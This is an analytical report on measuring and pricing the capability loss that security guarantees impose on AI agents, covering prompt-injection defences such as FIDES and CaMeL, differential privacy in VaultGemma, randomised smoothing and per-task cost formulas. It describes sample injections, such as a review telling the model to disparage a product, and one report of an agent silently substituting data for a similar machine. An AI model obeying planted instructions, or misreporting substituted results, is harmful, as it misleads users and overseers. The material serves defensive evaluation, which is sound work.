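Better models mainly reduce the losses caused by the model's own mistakes, such as confusing variable names or reading text unnecessarily. They still can't finish a task alone if the policy forbids a necessary action. A developer who expects the loss of capability to shrink as models improve should therefore find out how many failures come from mistakes and how many from the policy.

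The choice of tasks can affect the measured loss of capability more than the choice of model. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that earlier benchmarks lack open-ended tasks and helpful instructions from third parties, and they wrote 60 harder tasks that include both. *AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on another benchmark, cites their finding that CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any model they tried. It adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, so inadequate setup may explain part of this result. But CaMeL is designed to prevent agents from following third parties' instructions, even helpful ones, and from replanning during a task. A developer whose users need agents to do these things should expect a very large loss.

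### How many tasks a test needs

All of these benchmarks are small. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.75 and n = 97, this is about 8.6 percentage points in either direction.

Comparing two designs takes more tasks, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂, at the conventional 5% significance level. Each design then needs about this many tasks:

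n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant, 7.84, is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the drop. For a drop from 75% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,250 tasks per design. With 97 tasks per design, the developer could reliably detect only drops of about 19 points or more.

A paired comparison, which gives both designs the same tasks, needs considerably fewer of them. If q is the share of tasks that exactly one design completes, the developer needs about 7.84 × q / (p₁ − p₂)² tasks. Detecting a 5-point drop takes a little over 300 tasks if the designs disagree on 10% of them, and about 630 if they disagree on 20%. The three studies ran the same tasks under each design, but their tables report only totals, so readers can't do the paired calculation.

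Treating the rates as independent gives a cautious idea of which results are reliable. Fable 5's loss on AssetOpsBench is 21.4 points with a margin of about 10.5, so it is clearly real. GPT-5.5's loss is 5.4 points with a margin of 9.4, which is compatible with no loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the margins for CaMeL and its multi-agent version overlap for every model on AssetOpsBench, but overlap is weak evidence that two rates are equal. For GPT-4.1, the difference between the two versions is 16.1 points with a margin of 12.9, so the multi-agent version very probably lowered that model's rate.

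Repeating a test does not make up for having few tasks. Kolluri and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the results for FIDES on GPT-5 varied by about 3 points between runs. That variation reflects the model's randomness, not how much the result would change with a different set of 97 tasks.

### Finished tasks with something missing

Using a completion rate also means assuming that tasks marked as complete were done properly. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for defences against prompt injection in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. Their July 2026 note, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, gives the example of translating product reviews into Spanish when one review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model might obey the instruction, translate it or leave it out. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish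 translating the instruction from leaving it out, and the translation still reads fluently without it.

In 1,168 test examples, a model's answer shows whether it obeyed text planted in its input, treated the text as data, or dropped it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the planted text is a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys answers "California", one that treats the question as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that drops the question does neither. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the defences SecAlign and DefensiveTokens each kept the model from obeying the planted text in at least 98% of cases, but the model dropped the text in 26% of cases with SecAlign and 54% with DefensiveTokens. In a further 252 scenarios with tools, GPT-5.4 never obeyed the planted text but dropped it a third of the time.

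Hermon and colleagues define fidelity as the share of cases in which the model did not drop the text, so refusals and garbled answers count as faithful. Without any defence, Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% on fidelity but correctly handled the text as data in only 57% of cases. With SecAlign, its fidelity fell to 71%, but correct handling rose to 70%. A developer would learn more by counting correct handling.

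None of the defences in these tests came with a guarantee, but the problem could also arise in FIDES or CaMeL, because the quarantined model is an ordinary language model reading the same untrusted text. It might leave "please pay by Friday" out of an email summary because the phrase looks like an instruction, and the planning model, which never sees the email, would not notice. Peters-Gill and colleagues observed a related failure in CaMeL. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or period, and the agent above it carried on as if nothing had changed.

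### A measurement checklist

For the email agent, a developer could work through the following list before quoting any figure for the capability cost:

- Choose as the baseline the agent that the company would otherwise sell, including its approval rules. If that agent relies on a probabilistic safeguard, test it with the safeguard on. In attack tests on GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports completion rates of 61% with no defence, 32% with an injection detector and 70% with a defence that repeats the user's prompt.
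- Draw the tasks from real requests, and note what share of them require the agent to read an email before it can choose an action.
- Use the same model and tool descriptions for both designs, and put equal effort into their prompts. Keep the tasks used for tuning out of the test.
- Run the mechanism and the policy separately as well as together. Engineers can improve the mechanism, but whoever owns the policy has to decide whether to relax it.
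- Decide in advance how small a loss would change the decision, and calculate the number of tasks from that. Save the result of every task under every design so that the comparison can be paired.
- Report refusals for each design, and keep them in the main figure.
- Count approvals per completed task at several limits. Have real people handle some of them, with a few attacks mixed in.
- Plant harmless sentences that look like instructions and that a correct answer must include, then check whether they survive.
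- Record the tokens, model calls and waiting time for each task.
- Repeat the test when the underlying model changes.

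## Measure a guarantee that is built in during training

FIDES and CaMeL surround an ordinary language model, so a developer can switch them off for a task that doesn't need them. If the guarantee instead comes from training, any loss of capability affects every task. Suppose the company behind the email agent wants to train a model on its customers' messages. Labels on incoming mail won't stop the model from memorising one customer's bank details and repeating them to another, because the details would be inside the model. The usual mathematical protection against this is differential privacy.

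### How differential privacy works

A training method is differentially private if one person's data can change the probability of any result only slightly. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. Let A be a training method that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one person's data, and let O be any set of possible results. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

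Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can multiply the probability of a result, so a smaller ε is a stricter guarantee. Delta (δ) is a tiny amount added to that limit. Ignoring δ, ε = 2 allows the probability to grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain email had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the phone number in it, including that email in training could raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

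The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary training. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to improve its prediction on an example. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. No single example can then move the model very far.
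4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the result, to hide whether any one example was in the batch.
5. Update the model with the noisy average.

An accounting program then calculates ε for the whole run from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the dataset. Clipping and noise can each harm learning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) separates their effects by training each model with neither, with clipping alone and with both.

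### What VaultGemma protects

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. At the time, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, which don't correspond to people or documents. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together.

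In their blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a private fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply one that occurs in many. A phone number that appears on dozens of web pages therefore has little protection.

Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly because the multipliers compound. If information appears in k sequences, the bound uses kε in place of ε. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. With seven copies the multiplier is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which no longer rules out much. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data together when the developer knows which data belongs to which user. The email company knows this, and one customer's mailbox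 would fill many sequences, so it shouldn't copy VaultGemma's sequence-level unit.

Google also tested whether the model repeats its training text. It took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether the model produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some samples, and VaultGemma reproduced none. This is consistent with the guarantee, though ordinary Gemma models had already been reproducing less with each generation because of other changes in training. A developer who only wants to reduce verbatim copying should compare the guarantee with those cheaper changes.

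### Scores beside models without the guarantee

The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of about the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
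| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores about 14 points lower than Gemma 3 on average. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous, because the older GPT-2 averages 46% on the six tests with scores for both models, and VaultGemma averages 43%.

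ARC-Challenge questions usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. VaultGemma scores 12 points lower than Gemma 3 on this benchmark, which is nearly all of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing.

However, Gemma 3 is an imperfect baseline. VaultGemma uses the training data of the older Gemma 2 series, so some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer data and methods. Gemma 3's scores also vary between sources. NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model* page lists 63.2% on BoolQ, which would shrink the gap on that benchmark from about 7 points to 1. The best comparison would be a second one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without clipping or noise, but the VaultGemma report doesn't include one.

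Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, come closer to a matched comparison by including Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data but is twice its size. They had each model write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model split the text into individual claims and checked them against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was released before those articles were written. VaultGemma also trailed both Gemma models on AI topics and on a random selection of articles.

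Private models often replace rare facts with false ones instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. These errors matter for Google's *vaultgemma-1b* because its model card suggests fine-tuning the model for healthcare and finance.

The usual measures can miss this loss. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, the private version often predicted the text of science articles better than the ordinary version, but it was less accurate when it wrote its own text. A developer who tracks only prediction error during training could therefore conclude that privacy had not made the model less capable.

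### How much capability compute can buy back

A larger batch dilutes the noise in step 4, so a developer can recover some capability by paying for more computing. To find out how much, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise in the averaged gradient. Their main practical finding is that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. If training uses 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without.

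VaultGemma followed this approach. Google trained it on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the 13-trillion-token dataset. The standard estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

Ordinary training has a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas VaultGemma used about 53,000. Under the ordinary rule, the same compute would train a model with about 50 billion parameters:

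6 × M × 20M = 3.2 × 10²³, so M ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰

Comparing VaultGemma with another one-billion-parameter model therefore leaves out much of the capability lost to privacy. Factual recall depends heavily on model size. Within the Gemma 3 family, NVIDIA lists a TriviaQA score of 39.8% with one billion parameters and 65.8% with four billion. If the model has to run on a phone, an ordinary model of the same size is the right baseline. If the training budget is the main constraint, the developer should compare the private model with the best ordinary model it could train on the same budget.

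More compute eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little or no improvement beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To improve further, a developer also needs data from more people or a weaker guarantee. They estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

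Weakening the guarantee may not recover much capability either. At ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone working out whether a person's data was used, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was still closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught GPT-2 invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 1,311, a fact had to appear 30 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even those that appeared 60 times. The experiment was small, and VaultGemma evidently learned some facts at ε = 2 with its very large batches, so these thresholds won't apply directly to large training runs. But they suggest that a developer could give up nearly all of the protection and still lose a substantial amount of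 capability.

The scaling laws make the loss of capability easier to predict. In one comparison, a well-chosen configuration needed only a fifth of the compute to match the best conventional one. VaultGemma's final training error was within 1% of Google's prediction, so a developer can estimate this part of the capability loss before paying for the full run. Losses in factual accuracy still need a separate test.

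### Protecting only the fine-tuning data

No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing*, from November, still uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Google's follow-up work has included private fine-tuning, in which a developer applies differential privacy only while training an existing model on a company's own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for private fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a model that completes programmers' code.

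The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorised personal details from the web. That objection to the label is fair, but if the email company is concerned about its customers' messages, the narrower guarantee covers the right data and lets the model keep what it learned in ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant harm to GPT-J's existing knowledge from private fine-tuning.

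The guarantee instead limits how much the model learns from the new material. On articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of GPT-J's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the company would have paid for fine-tuning that produced no measurable gain. Better-matched public data can help. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports that choosing the pretraining mixture to suit the private task lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 13% at ε = 1.

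### Certified robustness to altered inputs

Randomised smoothing instead guarantees that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. Suppose the email agent uses an image classifier to screen attachments. An attacker may be able to alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mislabels it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label.

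Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R is about 0.64. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel completely or a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255. The proof covers only such small changes, so it wouldn't apply if someone added a sentence of instructions to an email. It also doesn't show that the original label was right.

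On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the results were:

| Noise σ | Size of change | Correct on unaltered images (%) | Correct with a certificate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44 | 12 |

Protecting against larger changes requires more noise, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. The classifier usually has to train on noisy images too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects results on a smaller dataset with ten categories, where earlier methods without this training certified only about 10% to 13% of images at a radius of 0.5, little better than guessing.

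More computing can recover some of the loss in two ways. The first is to label more noisy copies. The developer has to estimate p_A from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all n copies get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). With 200 copies and p_B set to 1 − p_A, the largest radius the developer can certify is about 1.8σ. With 100,000 copies it is about 3.8σ, so 500 times the computing roughly doubles the radius.

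Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from the limits of the proof. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples and reported accuracy under actual attacks up to 30 points higher than the certified figure. But those attacks were fixed, and a stronger attacker might lower accuracy further.

The other way is to use larger models. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) cleaned each noisy image with a 552-million-parameter image generator, then passed it to a 305-million-parameter classifier. Neither model needed special training, and the combination set a record for certified accuracy on ImageNet.

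More recent figures look better still. On the ten-category set, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing raised certified accuracy from 69.8% to 86.1% at a radius of 0.5, and from 29.2% to 81.0% at a radius of 3.0, with certification almost ten times faster. It measures changes by adding up their absolute sizes, so these radii aren't comparable with those in the table. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input, so before relying on this improvement, a developer should check that the certificate holds for the network itself and not only for the approximation.

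It is unclear whether any large developer uses randomised smoothing in a product. A developer that did would have to pay for extra computing on every image. VaultGemma, by contrast, needs extra computing only during training and costs no more to run than an ordinary model of the same design.

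## Turn the measured loss into a price per task

A developer may know that the guaranteed email agent fails five more tasks in every hundred without knowing whether that is too many. It depends on what a failed task costs and on whether the guarantee saves money elsewhere, for example by sparing users some approvals. Putting everything in dollars gives a single figure that the developer can later compare with the harm prevented:

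price per task = ΔF × C + T + D + E/N − ΔA × V

- ΔF is the added failure rate, and C is the cost of one failed task.
- T is the cost of the extra tokens per task, and D is the cost of the extra delay.
- E is the engineering cost, and N is the number of tasks over which the developer spreads it. For a guarantee built in during training, E includes the extra computing.
- ΔA is the number of approvals saved per task, and V is the cost of one approval.

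Here is an example with invented numbers. The guaranteed agent has a failure rate 5 percentage points higher, and each failure costs $8. For each task, it uses $0.05 more in tokens and saves 0.3 approvals, worth $0.50 each. It works in the background, so delay costs nothing, and it has so many users that the engineering cost per task is negligible.

0.05 × $8 + $0.05 − 0.3 × $0.50 = $0.40 + $0.05 − $0.15 = $0.30

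At a million tasks a year, that comes to $300,000. Most of it falls on customers, who have to redo the failed tasks. A developer interested only in its own loss would replace C with the revenue it loses per failure, which is harder to estimate.

### What a failed task costs

The simplest estimate is the cost of having a person do the task instead. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents in production, multiplies the hourly wage by the hours needed and by a factor for benefits, 1.3 in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private US employers paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, including benefits. Ten minutes of work therefore costs about $7.80, close to the $8 in the example. The factor of 1.3 may be low, since the bureau's figures for all civilian workers imply 1.46.

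The same capability loss costs far more on longer tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. It calculated the expected cost of using a model as the model's cost, plus the cost of an expert's review, plus (1 − w) times the cost of having the expert do the task, where w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human's. On average, a review cost $86 and doing the task cost $361. If a guarantee lowered w by 5 percentage points, the expert would still review everything, so the added cost would be 0.05 × $361, or about $18 per task, compared with $0.40 for the same drop in the email example.

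These estimates assume that someone notices the failure. The user of a FIDES agent can see when the policy blocks a message, but may not see when a summary leaves something out. When errors are hidden, people have to check correct work too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks each AI draft for exactly as long as is worthwhile. If the share of drafts with an error rises from q₁ to q₂, and both rates are high enough to justify checking, the worker spends an extra κ × ln(q₂/q₁) minutes on every draft, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error when the draft contains one.

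In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent failed 2.3% of office tasks. Five more percentage points would raise that to 7.3%. If κ is one minute and all the failures are hidden, each task needs about 1.2 more minutes of checking. That checking alone costs about $0.90, more than twice the $0.40 in the example. A developer should therefore count blocked tasks and wrong results separately.

Failure rates also don't measure how easily people can find the failures. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. People used each agent's stated confidence to choose which cases to review, and to reach a reliability target of 76%, they had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At an invented $20 per review, reviewing GPT-5.4's work would cost nearly $2 more per case.

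### Tokens, delay and engineering

Token use varies widely between designs. On the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an undefended GPT-4o agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections*. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that makes most decisions with fixed rules and calls a model only for the rest. The monitor added 17.7% to token use on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack.

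Agents that operate a whole computer can need many more tokens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL produced about 35 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, mainly because its plans had to cover every situation that might appear on the screen. The CaMeL runs allowed up to five attempts at each task, which may inflate the ratio. Adding a consistency check on web pages raised the total bill from $5.40 to $11.57.

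A design can multiply the price per task and still add little money if the original price is low. Even Prudentia, the most expensive design that Kolluri and colleagues priced, averaged less than five cents per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. The developer should include failed tasks in the average, because they tend to run longer. In *CURA* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, failed tasks cost an average of 31 cents, compared with 8.5 cents for solved ones.

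Token costs are easy to measure, so developers can overlook larger ones. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a model that checks a customer-service agent's work before anyone accepts it. The check cost less than a cent per task but rejected 16 correct results in 229 attempts. If each rejection led somebody to redo an $8 task, the total cost of the check would be about $0.56 per attempt.

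Delay can also cost more than tokens do. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 6.3 seconds per AgentDojo task without a defence, 10.3 seconds with its own mostly deterministic checks and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. If an employee waits for the result, CaMeL's extra 75 seconds cost about $0.98 at the average US rate, while ToolFence's extra 4 seconds cost about $0.05. If the employee does something else in the meantime, both delays cost almost nothing. How much CaMeL slows an agent depends on the model and the implementation, but *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, also found it at least ten times slower than an undefended agent.

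Benchmarks don't measure engineering work, so developers have to estimate it from their own records. The cost per task depends as much on the number of tasks as on the amount of work. For example, if labelling data and writing policies cost $200,000, that adds $0.20 per task over a million tasks and $20 over ten thousand. A small company may therefore find a guarantee too expensive even if the agent loses no capability.

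### What an approval costs

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done. At $46.89 an hour, those decisions cost $0.21 and $0.50. People approved 55% of the harmful requests with the cheaper plain prompt, but only 32.5% with the log. These times are plausible for web agents too, since *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people spent an average of 14 to 24 seconds per task intervening in one agent's work.

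Reading time is only part of the cost. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. A request that interrupts a programmer could therefore cost $8 or more, as much as a failed email task.

People also reject requests they should approve. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the full log turned down 12.5% of the harmless requests. If each mistaken refusal ruins an $8 task, these refusals add an average of $1.00 to the cost of reviewing a harmless request, twice the cost of the reading time. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than ordinary users would be.

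When the developer estimates how much a guarantee saves on approvals, it should leave out any approvals it could drop without one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model in which the right share of actions to review depends on the harm from an unreviewed action, the cost of a review and how far errors spread. In one illustration, the harm is a third of the review cost, and people should review only about a fifth of the actions. If the current agent asks for approval of every action, most of the possible saving comes from asking less often, which doesn't require a guarantee.

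### When the sign flips

A negative price means the guaranteed agent is cheaper to use, even without counting the attacks it stops. Each row below changes one input of the invented example.

| Change | Price per task |
|---|---|
| None | $0.30 |
| The current agent never asks for approval, so there are none to save | $0.45 |
| A user waits an extra 75 seconds for each task | $1.28 |
| A failed task costs $2 instead of $8 | $0.00 |
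| The guarantee saves 0.9 approvals per task instead of 0.3 | $0.00 |
| A better model cuts the added failures from 5 points to 1 | −$0.02 |
| Each approval costs $8 because it interrupts a programmer | −$1.95 |

When an input is hard to estimate, the developer can report the value at which the decision changes, as Lijo recommends for the cost of an error. Setting the price to zero and solving for the cost of a failure gives

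C* = (ΔA × V − T − D − E/N) / ΔF

In the example, this is ($0.15 − $0.05) / 0.05, or $2. A manager who doesn't know whether a failed task costs $6 or $12 may still be sure that it costs more than $2, and therefore that the guarantee has a positive price.

### An exchange rate between approvals and completed tasks

Published data can show how many approvals a design saves for each task it loses. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with 36.8 approvals, averaged over five runs. Prudentia completed 73.2% with 19.2 approvals. The exchange rate is

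(36.8 − 19.2) / (97 × (0.757 − 0.732)) = 17.6 / 2.4 ≈ 7.3 approvals saved per task lost

Both agents enforce the same policies, so this rate can help a developer choose between two designs with guarantees, but not decide whether to have a guarantee. Ignoring token costs, Prudentia is the better choice if a lost task costs less than 7.3 times as much as an approval. If an approval costs $0.50, the threshold is about $3.65 per lost task. If a lost task costs $8, FIDES is better unless an approval costs more than about $1.10.

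The figure of 7.3 approvals per task is very uncertain. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 2.7 points for the difference in completion, which is larger than the difference itself, so Prudentia may have lost no tasks. If it lost 8 points, the rate would be only 2.3 approvals per task. There was also no trade with o3-mini and GPT-5, because Prudentia completed more tasks than FIDES and needed fewer approvals. With GPT-4o the trade was reversed, and Prudentia needed about 3.2 extra approvals for each extra task it completed.

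Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only on completed tasks, so failing a task removes its approvals from the agent's total. If the 2.4 tasks that Prudentia lost would have needed three approvals each, about 7 of the 17.6 approvals saved came from failing those tasks. Real users would also see some approval requests on tasks that later fail. In most of the failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy did not allow. Vouching for a whole email also counts the same as approving one action, though it may take longer.

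To price the guarantee itself, the developer needs to compare each design with Basic, the plain agent that asks before every consequential action. The next table applies the invented prices of $8 and $0.50 to the published results and leaves out the costs of tokens, delay and engineering. A negative number of added failures means the guaranteed agent completed more tasks than Basic.

| Guaranteed agent | Model | Added failures (points) | Approvals saved per task | Price per task |
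|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudentia | GPT-4o | 10.8 | 0.37 | $0.68 |
| Prudentia | o4-mini | −3.1 | 0.30 | −$0.40 |
| Prudentia | GPT-5 | −7.7 | 0.46 | −$0.85 |
| FIDES | GPT-5 | −6.6 | 0.11 | −$0.58 |
| FIDES without any approvals | GPT-5 | 15.2 | 0.54 | $0.95 |

The last two rows describe the same agent and model. Letting FIDES ask for approval instead of failing changes the price by about $1.50, so the failure rate and the number of approvals must come from the same test setting. The negative prices may be too favourable, because the guaranteed agents had longer and more carefully tuned instructions than Basic. If the company's current agent acts without asking, FIDES working alone costs about $1.22 per task.

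### Why a uniform percentage misleads

Multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost of a failure is correct only if failures are equally common among cheap and expensive tasks. In general,

average of (ΔF × C) = (average ΔF) × (average C) + covariance of ΔF and C

The covariance is positive when the guarantee causes more failures in tasks that are expensive to fail. Suppose a failure costs $2 in each of 90 tasks and $62 in each of another 10, so the average is $8. Five added failures cost $10 if they are all in the $2 tasks and $310 if they are all in the $62 tasks. With the other inputs from the first example, the price per task is zero in the first case and $3.00 in the second, although the completion rate drops by 5 points in both.

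Real tasks are about this uneven in value. The 220 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues released had a median value of $175, a mean of $398 and a maximum of $4,114. Models also did worse on tasks that take people longer. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures came from planning too early, and long tasks probably have more points at which a plan needs to change. It is reasonable to expect a positive covariance, and a developer can check by recording a dollar value for each test task and adding up the values of those that only the unguarded agent completes.

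Sometimes the guarantee removes an entire feature. A FIDES agent can't pay whatever a bill specifies, so a customer who wants that loses the whole feature, even if it made up few of the test tasks. For customers who stay, a missing feature may do less harm than the same number of random failures, because they know not to ask and don't waste time on failed attempts. Other customers will leave. If paying bills is one of every ten tasks that a customer gives the agent, and the customer cancels over it, the developer loses the revenue from all ten. The developer should therefore list the features that the guarantee removes, find out how many customers depend on each, and price those losses separately from the failure rate.

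## Compare the price with the harm prevented

At $0.30 per task, the guarantee for the invented email agent costs $30,000 a month if customers run 100,000 tasks. Whether that is too much depends on how many leaks the guarantee prevents and what each leak costs. The developer should count only the leaks that would get past the best available probabilistic safeguard, because that safeguard could stop the rest without a guarantee.

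Suppose attackers target one task in 1,000, and a good classifier keeps their success rate down to 0.1%. The agent then faces 100 attacks a month, and an average of 0.1 succeed. The guarantee would prevent about one incident every ten months, so it breaks even if an incident costs $30,000 / 0.1 = $300,000. In general, the break-even loss per incident is

L* = P / (a × s)

where P is the price per task, a is the share of tasks that attackers target, and s is the success rate against the current safeguard. The number of tasks cancels out, since a company with more customers has more incidents but also pays more for the guarantee.

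Compared with no protection, the guarantee looks worthwhile for almost any leak, because the break-even loss is about $2,300 at the 12.9% attack success rate that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured on unprotected systems. But most of the benefit would come from stopping attacks that a classifier could also stop.

The probabilistic safeguard also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring its research models at roughly 20% of the computing monitored. If the email agent had a similar monitor and used $0.25 of computing per task, monitoring would cost $0.05. A guarantee that replaced the monitor would save that $0.05, so its net cost would be $0.25 per task instead of $0.30, and the break-even loss would fall to $250,000. But many developers would keep both, because label checks don't catch a model's own mistakes.

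Other corrections raise the break-even loss. If mislabelled data lets 0.02% of attacks succeed despite the guarantee, the guarantee lowers the success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, and the break-even loss is $375,000. If the labels are perfect but half the incidents are of a kind the guarantee doesn't cover, the break-even loss is $600,000.

The cost of an incident is harder to estimate. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. One hijacked email task would usually cost much less. But if about 6% of incidents cost $4.88 million and the rest cost $10,000, the average is about $300,000. The developer therefore mainly needs to know how often a single hijacked task could lead to a major breach.

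### Zero successes in 720 attempts

A developer might reply that its safeguard already stops everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a commissioned test of its coding agent with a classifier checking the agent's actions. If the true success rate were zero, the guarantee would prevent no further harm, so it wouldn't be worth any loss of capability.

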